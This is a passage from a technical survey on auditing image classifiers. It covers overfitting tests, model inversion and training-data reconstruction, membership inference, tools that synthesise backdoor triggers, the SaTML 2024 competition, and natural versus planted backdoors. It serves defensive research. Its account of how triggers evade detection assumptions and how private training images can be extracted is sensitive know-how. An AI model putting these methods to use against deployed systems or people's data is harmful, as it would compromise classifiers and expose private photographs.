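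To test the worst case, Odunlami and colleagues trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. It misclassified 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of real ones. This was possible because networks can tell generated images from real ones almost perfectly, even when the generated ones look like photographs to people. Odunlami and colleagues point out that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier, which should reassure a buyer who worries only about overfitting. But a buyer who distrusts the supplier can't assume ordinary training, and would need real images to detect such a classifier.

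### Checking for tuning to a public test set

Researchers have tested their classifiers on the same few public test sets for years and usually publish the versions that score best, so scores could rise partly because the classifiers suit those particular images. New images from the same source would show whether this has happened, but they are usually unavailable, and a newly collected set may differ from the old one in other ways. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, devised a test that needs only the original test set.

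They shift each correctly classified test image by up to five pixels in each direction, looking for a shift that makes the network err. If several shifts do, they choose the one where the network is most confident in its wrong answer. Images that the network already misclassifies stay where they are. The shifted images contain far too many errors to give a fair error rate, so each error gets a weight

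$$h(x) = \frac{1}{1 + n(x)},$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of neighbouring images that the procedure would move onto $x$. The weighted error estimate for $m$ test images is then

$$\hat{R}_g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq y_i\big]\, h(x'_i),$$

where $x'_i$ is the $i$-th image after any shift and $y_i$ is its correct label.

Suppose A, B, C and D are four equally likely views of the same toaster, a few pixels apart, and the network misclassifies only D, so its true error rate on these views is 25%. The procedure moves A, B and C onto D, so all four become errors, but each has a weight of 1/4 and the estimate is again 25%. Now suppose the test set contains only A, B and C, and the developers chose this network because it classified them correctly. The ordinary test error is zero, but the weighted estimate is still 25%. A large difference between the two estimates suggests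 that the network and the test set are not independent.

Small differences arise by chance, so Werpachowski and colleagues compute the difference for each image and average the results. They reject independence if the size of the average, $|\bar{T}|$, satisfies

$$|\bar{T}| > \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \ln(3/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{4.5\,\ln(3/\delta)}{m},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the differences and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With an invented variance of 0.04 and a 5% risk, the average difference has to exceed about 0.76 percentage points for 10,000 images, but only about 0.06 points for a million.

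As a check, the researchers applied the test to the images that VGG16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, had trained on. The test detected the expected dependence at a confidence level of 99.9994% with all 1,271,167 images. Random shifts and the smallest shift that caused an error were both too weak to detect it. On the ImageNet test set, the p-value was 0.96, which gives no evidence of tuning. For ResNet50, another popular design, the p-value was 1 even after 120 separately trained networks were combined.

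Werpachowski and colleagues say the test may have been too weak to find tuning. It also failed to detect overfitting to the training set when they used only as many training images as there are test images. The ImageNet result is therefore compatible with some tuning, although they give independent reasons to expect little, such as the large test set. The test also requires that a shifted photograph be as likely to occur as the original, so it can't be used on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where objects are deliberately centred.

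### Recovering what a network has stored

Memorisation concerns single examples, so an average error rate says little about it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic study of attacks that reconstruct training data, use a definition by Feldman:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus i)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big].$$

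$\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the training procedure run on dataset $D$, and $D \setminus i$ is the same dataset without example $i$. If networks trained with a certain photograph classify it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 40% of the time, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.55. Measuring this score requires the training set and training many networks, so an auditor with only one finished network can't do it and has to try to extract images from that network instead.

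Model inversion, which DeepInspect uses to make substitutes for clean images, began as an attack on privacy. The attacker looks for an image that the network confidently assigns to, say, a particular person. To avoid results that look like noise, recent attacks search among the outputs of an image generator $G$ trained on public pictures:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\; -\log P(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(w).$$

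Here $w$ is the generator's input, $y$ is the chosen class and $P$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. The last term favours inputs that give realistic pictures, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker doesn't need the training set, but most of these attacks need the network's gradients.

The generator makes the results look convincing and also makes them harder to interpret. It can draw a realistic face whether or not the network stores one. Researchers usually check the result with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs, and call the attack a success if this classifier names the same person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, showed that this check is unreliable. They instead gave Gemini 2.0, a multimodal language model, each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether it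 showed the same person. These are some of their results:

| Attack | Private photographs | Generator trained on | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | Photographs of other people (FFHQ) | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | Photographs of other people (FFHQ) | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | Faces from works of art (MetFaces) | 72.50% | 1.56% |
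| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | Photographs of other people (FFHQ) | 88.67% | 48.47% |

Gemini also makes mistakes, with a false positive rate of 4.41% on real photographs of different people, so the 1.56% in the third row may include no successful reconstructions. For the same row, measuring success with a second classifier would have given a rate of almost three quarters.

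Ho and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the false successes to adversarial examples. The search finds features that raise the target's score without resembling the target, and these features also fool another network trained on the same data. In one test, the second classifier labelled reconstructions as the target person 89.04% of the time, even though they did not show that person. For random photographs of strangers, each assigned a target at random, the rate was 0.94%. Agreement between two networks trained on the same data is therefore poor evidence that either has stored the picture.

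A generated image can be a good likeness of a person without being a training photograph. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, distinguish a person's general appearance across all their training photographs from the content of one photograph, and find that many single photographs resist even the most advanced attack. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the example of an attack on a cat-and-dog classifier that produces cats and dogs but none of the training images. Such an attack still reveals what kind of data the network was trained on, which may matter for privacy.

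None of the ten attacks that Wen and colleagues tested reconstructed a training set exactly. They measured coverage, the share of training images that are the closest match to at least one reconstruction. For Revealer, an attack that uses a GAN, coverage on face photographs fell from 100% with 1,000 training images to about 32% with 20,000. They interpret this drop as a sign that current attacks mostly capture general information about the data. Coverage needs to be reported with a measure of closeness, because the closest match can still be a poor one. MI-Face, the oldest attack they tested, also reached 100% coverage with 1,000 images, although its reconstructions had almost no structural similarity to the real photographs.

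### Working backwards from the weights

Another kind of attack starts from the weights. Haim and colleagues introduced it in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). It relies on a mathematical result about certain two-class networks. After long enough training, and under some assumptions, their weights $\theta$ approach a sum of contributions from individual training images:

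$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla_\theta \big[y_i\, \Phi(\theta; x_i)\big], \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0.$$

$\Phi$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the contribution from image $x_i$. The attacker knows $\theta$ and searches for images and contributions that add up to it. Only the images nearest the boundary between the two classes contribute, so the attack can't recover the others.

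In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that many different sets of images can satisfy this equation equally well. One can often merge two training images into a weighted average, or split one image into two by changing it in opposite directions, as long as the same internal units respond. For two-layer networks whose training images don't vary in every possible direction, the alternatives can be arbitrarily far from the real images. For example, MNIST digits have a dark corner where pixels are always zero in training. A digit can be split into one version where such a pixel is very bright and another where it is far below zero, and together the two versions explain the weights as well as the real digit does.

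An attacker who knows that pixel values can't be negative would reject that pair, so prior knowledge matters a great deal. In experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR images, Refael and colleagues found that the less the attacker knew about the range of the data, the further the reconstructions were from the training images. They also found that more thoroughly trained networks were less vulnerable, which is unexpected if memorisation simply grows with training.

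*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) measures how many parameters a model needs to fit its training labels perfectly and finds a separate threshold for allowing its training data to be reconstructed. One of its experiments, on vision transformers, used only five CIFAR-10 images, far fewer than a commercial training set contains.

### Proving that a recovered image is a training image

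A researcher who has the training set can search it for the image closest to the recovered one, but a close match is not enough to show memorisation, because photographs of the same person or breed of dog are often alike. The comparison should therefore include photographs that the network never trained on, taken from the same source. If the recovered image is about as close to some of these as to its nearest training image, it probably shows the class in general. If it reproduces accidental details of one training photograph, such as a scratch or a stranger in the background, and no unused photograph is similarly close, it is unlikely to be an average of the class.

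To test whether the image came from the generator rather than the suspect network, the researcher can repeat the search with the same generator and a network trained without the photograph in question. If the same image appears again, it didn't come from the suspect network. The researcher should also check whether the generator's training set contains the photograph, since the generator may have memorised it.

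Someone who doesn't have the training set can't make most of these comparisons. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, discuss people who want to prove that a network trained on their work. Membership inference estimates whether a particular item was in the training set. A positive result is proof only if it would be very unlikely for a network that never trained on the item, and an outsider usually can't produce such a network to check. They argue that extracting the data itself can be sound evidence, and so can planted test items known as canaries. For example, a photographer could pick one of 1,000 faint patterns at random, keep the choice secret, and add the pattern to her pictures before publishing them. A network that never trained on those pictures would have a one in 1,000 chance of responding more strongly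 to that pattern than to the other 999.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a network's owner can also dispute a membership claim by forging a training log in which the network never used the disputed item. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that a good enough membership test can lead to reconstruction when the attacker designs the distribution of the data. But the test's false-positive rate has to shrink with the square of the number of training examples, to on the order of one in a hundred million or less for 10,000 examples.

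The methods differ in whether the auditor needs the training set:

| Method | Needs the training set? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-based prediction of test error | Yes, to train the generator | The network's labels |
| Ready-made synthetic test set | No | Classes that match the network's |
| Hoang Thanh and colleagues' bound | No | A generator and a few real labelled examples |
| Test for tuning to a test set | No | The labelled test set and the network's output probabilities |
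| Feldman's memorisation score | Yes | Many rounds of training |
| Model inversion with a generator | No | Public images of a similar kind, and usually gradients |
| Reconstruction from weights | No | All the weights, and some knowledge of the data |
| Confirming a recovered image | Usually | Unused images for comparison, or a canary |

### What overfitting says about backdoors

A positive result from any of the overfitting tests is not evidence of a backdoor, because it is about as likely without one. Werpachowski and colleagues got their strongest positive result when they tested VGG16, an ordinary public classifier, on its own training images. Too little data or too much training can easily cause a gap between training and test error. Suppose that 90% of clean networks and 90% of backdoored ones have a noticeable gap. An auditor who thought a network had a one in 100 chance of containing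 a backdoor should leave that estimate unchanged after finding a gap.

A negative result doesn't rule out a backdoor either. A generator trained on clean images produces clean images, and a good score on them doesn't show how the network classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it. The test for tuning has the same limitation, since shifting a photograph by five pixels doesn't add a trigger such as the yellow square.

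Giving the auditor the poisoned training set doesn't fix this. Suppose that a tenth of the training images carry a trigger and the attacker's label, and that the generator learns to reproduce them in the same proportion. The network might misclassify 6% of the clean generated images, but only 1% of the triggered ones if the attacker's labels count as correct. Its overall error would be 5.5%, so the backdoor would make the network look slightly better. The auditor might notice strange yellow squares by looking at the generated images, but the error rate wouldn't reveal them. The comparison with benign overfitting behind TRODO doesn't change this, because TRODO never measures the gap between training and test error.

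Memorisation is equally weak evidence of a backdoor on its own, since clean networks also memorise training examples. The content of a recovered example could be more informative. If a reconstruction returned a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", the auditor could test the square as a candidate trigger by pasting it onto new photographs of stop signs and checking whether the network classifies them as speed limit signs.

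## Whether people can recognise triggers and shortcuts in generated images

A generated image is more useful to an auditor if a person can recognise what it shows. An auditor who recognises a yellow square, for example, can guess that it causes the wrong label and test this by putting one on a real stop sign. A cloud of coloured specks might fool the classifier just as well, but the auditor wouldn't know what to look for in the world or what to ask the supplier about.

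A person's guess that an object in a generated image is a trigger or shortcut is only a hypothesis. People see familiar objects in ambiguous pictures, and the image generator may have produced the object for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

### Choosing how confident the classifier should be

DISTIL and most other trigger searches try to maximise the classifier's confidence. *BAYES-PROBE* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), later renamed Bayes-TrEx, lets the auditor choose the confidence instead. It can produce realistic images that a classifier classifies as an 8 with near certainty, or images to which it gives equal probability of being an 8 or a 9.

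The realism comes from a generator $g$, whose input is a list of random numbers $z$. To find images that the classifier confidently assigns to class $i$, Bayes-TrEx samples $z$ with probability proportional to

$$p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1 - f_i(g(z))\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $p(z)$ is high for ordinary images and $f_i$ is the classifier's probability for class $i$. Random sampling would almost never hit a confidence of exactly 1, so $\sigma$, which Booth and colleagues set to 0.05, allows near misses. An image with a confidence of 0.95 is one $\sigma$ away and gets a factor of about 0.61. An image with a confidence of 0.80 is four $\sigma$ away and gets about 0.0003. If the two are equally ordinary, the first will turn up about 1,800 times as often.

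There are too many possible values of $z$ to list, so the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each value in proportion to this product. One version needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it works with black-box access. To find images on the border between two classes, the method targets equal probabilities for those classes, with both exceeding all the others by 0.5.

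Booth and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They generated images that the classifier scored between "T-shirt" and "trousers", and even those it scored as 90% T-shirt had two legs. This suggests that the classifier relies heavily on legs to identify trousers, and anyone can see this from a row of the pictures.

To find mistakes, they trained the generator on every class except one, then searched for images that the classifier confidently put in the missing class. Since the generator had never learned to draw that class, nearly all of these images were misclassified. Some very thin 8s were classified as 1s, some stretched 9s as 4s, and chunky shoes as bags. They did something similar with CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders. They added cones to the drawing program, removed one of the original shapes,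 and still found scenes in which the classifier wrongly detected the removed shape.

The method sometimes finds no image, and this result is hard to interpret. Booth and colleagues found no image halfway between a 7 and a 0, and when they used a GAN as the generator, most searches for intermediate confidences failed. They suggest that the classifier may be overconfident or that their method may have failed.

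Bayes-TrEx is also much better suited to finding shortcuts than planted triggers, because its generator will almost never produce anything as unusual as the bright corner pixel in BadNets.

### Changing one image until the answer changes

A counterfactual is a slightly altered version of an image that the classifier labels differently from the original. An adversarially perturbed image also fits this description, but people can't interpret the change. Researchers therefore search among the outputs of a generator, where a small step changes the shape of a stroke or the colour of the ground instead of adding noise.

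Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, used a normalising flow, a generator that runs in both directions, so every image $x$ has an exact code $z = g^{-1}(x)$. The search starts from that code and repeatedly takes the step

$$z \leftarrow z + \lambda\, \frac{\partial s}{\partial z},$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size and $s$ is the score to increase. For an ordinary counterfactual, $s$ would be the classifier's score for another class. Joung and colleagues trained a small second network, the prober, to read the classifier's internal features and predict whether its answer is right, and used the prober's score for "right" as $s$. The auditor then doesn't need to know the correct label. When the classifier calls a handwritten 4 a 9, the search alters the parts of the digit that made it ambiguous.

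They showed counterfactuals only for MNIST, and the prober was less convincing on harder images. On ten easy ImageNet classes, it correctly predicted whether the classifier was right 84.59% of the time. The classifier gave 6.54 correct answers there for every mistake, so always predicting "right" would have scored about 87%.

For photographs, a diffusion model with classifier guidance can replace the flow if it starts from a noisy copy of the picture and a penalty keeps the result close to the original. Suppose the classifier labels an edited photograph of a sheep "cow", and the only visible change is greener ground. The classifier may be relying on grass, or the diffusion model may have added grass because its own training photographs showed cows on grass, while the classifier responded to something less visible, such as the texture of the coat. To test whether grass matters, the auditor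 can take new photographs of real sheep on grass and on bare ground and check whether the classifier says "cow" more often for the first group.

### Can people pick out a planted trigger?

To measure how often people guess triggers correctly, experimenters need a network whose triggers they already know. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of the triggers were patches (a smiley, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry). Four were styles, which repaint the whole image to look like jaguar fur, elephant skin, jelly beans or wood grain. The other four were natural objects (a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut).

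Casper and colleagues planted the object triggers by relabelling photographs that already contained the object, so that some pictures with forks, for example, were labelled "cicada". They compare this to how any network trained on ImageNet associates forks with food, so these four backdoors closely resemble natural shortcuts. They were the weakest backdoors, with attack success rates between 31% and 43%, compared with 92% to 98% for the patches and 82% to 100% for the styles. Planting all the backdoors lowered the network's clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

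The team then ran nine tools that synthesise images from the network's responses and use no photographs of the triggers. For each backdoor, they generated 100 images per tool and kept the ten best-scoring ones. They showed these to 100 people, with a different group for each tool, and asked which of eight options the images resembled. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the average percentage of people who chose the real trigger.

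| Tool | How it makes images | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Neural Cleanse with extra penalties | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation | A small network paints an image that maximises the target's score | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | Adjusts the pixels of a patch so that it works anywhere on many photographs | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | Adjusts the internal values of an image generator that draws the patch | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
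| RFLA-Gen | Retrains the generator, which can then draw many patches | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | Finds real photographs that affect the network as RFLA patches do | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine tools | Shows people every tool's images | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The three tools not listed were other versions of feature visualisation, which averaged between 12% and 24%.

TABOR's low score suggests that people may struggle to recognise what the most common trigger searches find. A pattern from such a search can be good evidence that a network has a backdoor even if it means nothing to the person looking at it. The tools based on image generators did far better with objects, probably because a generator trained on photographs can produce recognisable images of a fork or a sandwich.

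The strength of a backdoor had little to do with how easily people recognised its trigger. The object triggers had by far the lowest attack success rates, but with the best tools, people recognised them more often than the other triggers. The elephant-skin style had a 100% attack success rate, yet at most 43% of people identified it with any single tool, and only 4% did when they saw the images from all nine tools.

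Some results were far below chance. Only one person in 100 chose the fork after seeing RFLA-Gen's images for it. With random guessing, the probability of one or no correct answers would have been about one in 40,000, so the images must have looked more like one of the wrong options. Such a resemblance can also lead people to the right answer when a method hasn't recovered the trigger. After seeing TABOR's images, 45% of people correctly chose the jelly beans, but the images' bright specks of colour would look a little like jelly beans whatever the trigger was, and Casper and colleagues saw no compelling evidence that TABOR had succeeded.

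The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than a real audit. Someone who sees a brown and green blob may well pick "sandwich" from a list of eight options. An auditor has no such list and might mistake the same blob for moss.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's answer. They gave these tools images that already contained the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have. Most were still little or no better at locating it than a simple edge detector.

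Surveys are expensive, so Casper and colleagues tried replacing people with CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures and captions match. CLIP's average confidence in the right option was between 6% and 21%, depending on the tool, and they concluded that people were the better judges. Researchers have begun to use newer, much more capable models for similar tasks. Ho and colleagues, for example, used Gemini to compare reconstructed faces with real ones. A better model would make surveys cheaper, but like the people surveyed, it would only identify what an image looks like. An auditor also needs to know whether the suspect network responds to what was identified.

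### The 2024 competition

Casper's group turned the experiment into a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It used the same ResNet-50, which had four object triggers that the group had kept secret, in addition to the 12 known triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its two challenges. In the first, entrants submitted ten images or captions for each known trigger, and 100 people answered the same eight-option questions. The record to beat was 49%, which people had reached with all nine tools together. In the second, entrants had to name the secret triggers using any method.

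The final ranking in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* and the guesses in the competition report give these results:

| Entry | Rank in the survey | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1, new record | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| FEUD | 2 | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | 3 | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
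| Prototype Generation | 4 | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Did not enter | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The column headings give each target class, with its secret trigger in brackets.

The winning entry, RFLA-Gen2, came from a team led by Yun. It was the only entry to beat 49%, and it identified all four secret triggers. Like RFLA-Gen, it retrains an image generator to produce patches that make the network classify photographs as the target class, and it penalises patches that look like the target itself. It also uses a side effect of backdoors: a network trained to label images containing a fork as "cicada" may also become more likely to give that label to images of similar-looking objects, such as spatulas. RFLA-Gen2 finds such confusions by comparing the backdoored network's outputs with a clean network's, and favours patches that fit them.

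TextCAVs, by Nicolson, tests words instead of generating images. It trains a linear map from CLIP's representation of a phrase to the suspect network's internal features, so the word "carrot" becomes a direction among those features. It then calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "drum". Doing this for a list of words from a language model ranks the concepts for every class. Many of the top concepts will be legitimate, so the automatic version subtracts the ranking of a clean network. A person can also type in new words and get a result immediately, and *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the secret triggers as a demonstration of this interactive debugging.

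Both entries with four correct answers came from methods that can compare the suspect network with a clean one. This probably helped, because several of the wrong guesses look like natural features of the target class. Boxing gloves are often near punching bags, and a barrel is shaped like a drum. A clean network would respond to those features too, so a comparison should rule them out. An auditor could sometimes make the same comparison. The competition's network, for example, started as an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50, and clean copies of that are easy to find.

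The secret triggers were a more realistic test than the survey because entrants had no list of options to choose from. They were still easier than an audit because entrants knew that there were four backdoors and that natural objects triggered them, and the organisers appear to have told them the target classes. Casper and colleagues note that style triggers remained hard to identify, either because current tools can't represent them or because people can't recognise them.

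### FEUD and the convincing wrong object

The second-placed entry, FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), came from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and has three stages.

The method first estimates a patch, using gradients to find pixels that make the network predict the target class wherever the patch is placed. Extra terms in the loss increase contrast, reduce abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and steer the patch away from features typical of the target class. The auditor supplies five images of the target's main features for this last term, as Moore and Shriver explain in *feud*, the published code. A captioning program based on CLIP then describes the patch. Finally, a diffusion model uses the patch and caption to redraw the patch as a more realistic picture.

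Reese and colleagues give the captions and the survey results. The table lists some of them beside the earlier results for the plain adversarial patch, which FEUD's first stage resembles.

| Trigger | Target class | What FEUD's caption describes | Recognised from adversarial patch | Recognised from FEUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Albatross | A clownfish in the water | 54% | 92% |
| Sandwich | Mobile phone | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 3% | 88% |
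| Doughnut | Spoonbill | Three doughnuts in a bag | 6% | 76% |
| Strawberry | Goose | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 49% | 17% |
| Apple | Bucket | Someone holding a blue and green object | 1% | 3% |
| Jaguar style | Vizsla, a breed of dog | A dog on grass with a toy | 22% | 13% |
| Elephant-skin style | Ice cream | A plate of food with bananas | 3% | 5% |
| Wood-grain style | Capuchin monkey | Birds on a tree branch | 14% | 5% |

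FEUD averaged about 45% over all 12 triggers, compared with 30% for the adversarial patch, and the gains for the sandwich and the doughnut were very large. The comparison isn't controlled, because different people took the two surveys and FEUD's first stage has additional penalties. The captions and the diffusion model may therefore not account for all of the gains, or for all of the poor result on the strawberry.

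The four style triggers averaged 12.5%, which is what random guessing would give. Reese and colleagues explain that FEUD's designers had patches in mind. Judging by the captions, the first stage also seems to have drifted towards the target class despite the penalty meant to prevent it. The target class for the jaguar style was a breed of dog, and the caption describes a dog. The target for elephant skin was ice cream, and the caption describes a plate with bananas, which is close to a banana split.

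The later stages then hide the problem. A captioning model might give a smudge a 30% chance of being a dog and a 25% chance of being a leopard, with the rest spread over dozens of other things. It has to produce a caption, so it outputs "a dog". The diffusion model receives that caption along with the smudge and draws a clear dog. Anyone who sees only the final picture will be sure that it shows a dog, although the evidence for one was never better than 30%. Neither stage uses the suspect network, so they can't add information about what it responds to. They can only make the information from the first stage easier or harder for a person to use.

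A vision-language model would be a poor safeguard against this error, because it would also correctly label the refined picture "dog". It would be more useful to show it the unrefined patch, ask for several possible descriptions with a probability for each, and keep all of them for later analysis.

### Trying the object on new photographs

An auditor can check whether they have identified the right object by testing it on the suspect network. If they think that forks make the network label images "cicada", they can paste photographs of real forks onto 200 new pictures of other things and count how many get that label. The planted fork had an attack success rate of 30.8%, so if pasted forks worked equally well, the count would be about 62. As a control, they can paste an unrelated object, such as a key, at the same size and in the same places. In a network with 1,000 classes, the key should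 produce almost no "cicada" labels.

The auditor can learn more by testing the original patch, the refined picture and the real object separately. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that a synthetic patch may look like something familiar but work through motifs that people don't notice. If the original patch changes the labels and a photograph of a fork doesn't, the network has a weakness but "fork" is the wrong name for it. If the refined picture fails too, the diffusion model has probably removed whatever made the patch work. FEUD's results show how many people recognised the refined pictures, but not how many photographs those pictures would make the network mislabel.

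A failed test doesn't always mean the guess was wrong, because some triggers work on only one source class. The green star, for example, made the classifier label only wallets as orangutans, so the auditor would need to include enough wallets and sort the results by source class. A style can't be pasted onto a photograph, so the auditor has to repaint the whole photograph in that style.

SNAFUE includes this test, pasting real photographs onto other images and keeping the ones that fool the network most, but it identified only one of the four secret triggers. For one of the others, a potted plant, it guessed boxing gloves, which may also make the network answer "punching bag".

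## Telling a planted trigger from a natural shortcut

Suppose an auditor finds that a fork in an image makes a classifier label it "cicada". Someone may have relabelled photographs of forks, as Casper's group did, or the training data may have linked the two by accident. The classifier's answers can look the same in both cases. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that more testing alone can't show which happened, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, even someone with the whole training set can't tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

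### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs without changing the labels. Networks trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. Yet every altered photograph was correctly labeled, since it still showed a cat. If many owners had photographed their cats in hats, the dataset could have looked much the same without an attacker.

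An attacker can sometimes manipulate a classifier without changing its training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes classifiers more likely to label them "deer". Nobody planted these weaknesses, so they aren't backdoors, but an attacker can use them in the same way.

Researchers often look for poisoned images by treating them as outliers, which works when they know what normal data look like. If adult heights roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10, a cluster of entries at 250 is almost certainly false. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs well enough to say how many cats should be wearing hats. Every detection method therefore has to rely on assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues list four common ones and how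 each can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned images form a separate group in the network's internal features | An attacker who knows this can make them blend in |
| The trigger is small, or has some other restricted form | The hat doesn't fit the restrictions |
| Poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones | In some clean-label attacks they do |
| The features needed for good accuracy all occur in more images than the attacker can alter | Many useful features are rare |

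### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they imagine training many networks on random parts of the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of the training images have that feature. The output here measures how strongly a network favours the label that an image carries in the dataset, which for a poisoned image may be the attacker's label. The strength of the feature is then

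$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

the effect of adding one more image that has it. One more photograph of a rare breed of dog may help a network a great deal with that breed, while one more photograph with some sky in it changes almost nothing.

They expect a trigger to be strong because it has no effect on a network trained without the poisoned images but controls the output of a network trained on all of them. As poisoned images are added, the output has to rise steeply at some point. If another equally common feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature first.

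The team tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight poisoning setups. For each setup, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each training image affects the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, removed the top-scoring tenth of the dataset (a fifth in one setup) and trained a new network. Before the removal, networks classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered images correctly, depending on the setup. Afterwards, they classified at least 83.1% correctly in every setup, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

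The assumption failed at first when poisoned images made up 5% of the data. Subsets with half of the data still contained enough poisoned images for the networks to learn the trigger completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Reducing the subsets to 30% of the data solved the problem.

Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin and that the estimates of each image's effect are accurate, the ideal version of the search provably finds exactly the poisoned images. But the search doesn't show that anyone poisoned the data, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the same procedure would remove a tenth of its images too. Someone auditing a finished classifier usually has neither the dataset nor the means to train 100,000 networks, but can still ask whether a suspected trigger is stronger than anything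 a clean network would respond to.

### Strong weaknesses in clean networks

Clean networks respond very strongly to some patterns. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 networks trained normally on clean data, 40 of them image classifiers. They looked for a single change that makes a network that is accurate on normal inputs give a chosen wrong answer on most inputs, even though a person would still put the altered inputs in their original classes. They call such a weakness a natural backdoor, and their definition deliberately leaves out how it arose.

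They found 315 of these weaknesses, with at least one in every network. For example, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made a clean ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. A planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%. Neural Cleanse found only 24 of the 315, and the best of the three existing scanners they tried found 65.

To see which kinds of trigger have natural counterparts, Tao and colleagues adapted their search to one type of attack at a time. These are some of the attack success rates on 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the most vulnerable of the five or six target classes they tried on each:

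| Kind of change | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the picture replaced by another class | 99.95% | 99.86% | 100% |
| Patch | 88.31% | 75.89% | 95.54% |
| Faint pattern blended over the picture | 86.39% | 61.34% | 99.91% |
| Colour filter | 67.99% | 29.51% | 94.41% |
| Warp, as in WaNet | 31.50% | 18.90% | 46.38% |

The first row is generous, since a car with half an aeroplane over it is arguably no longer just a car. The last row is more useful to an auditor, because if clean networks rarely respond to slight warps, a warp that works 95% of the time is much more suspicious than a patch that works as often. However, a better search might find natural warps that this one missed.

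The search also found a weakness that didn't match any known attack. A fixed change to the images' spatial frequencies, which looks like raindrops or ripples, worked 89.40% of the time on average across 20 networks. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes similar natural weaknesses in models that process program code.

### Patches on TrojAI's traffic signs

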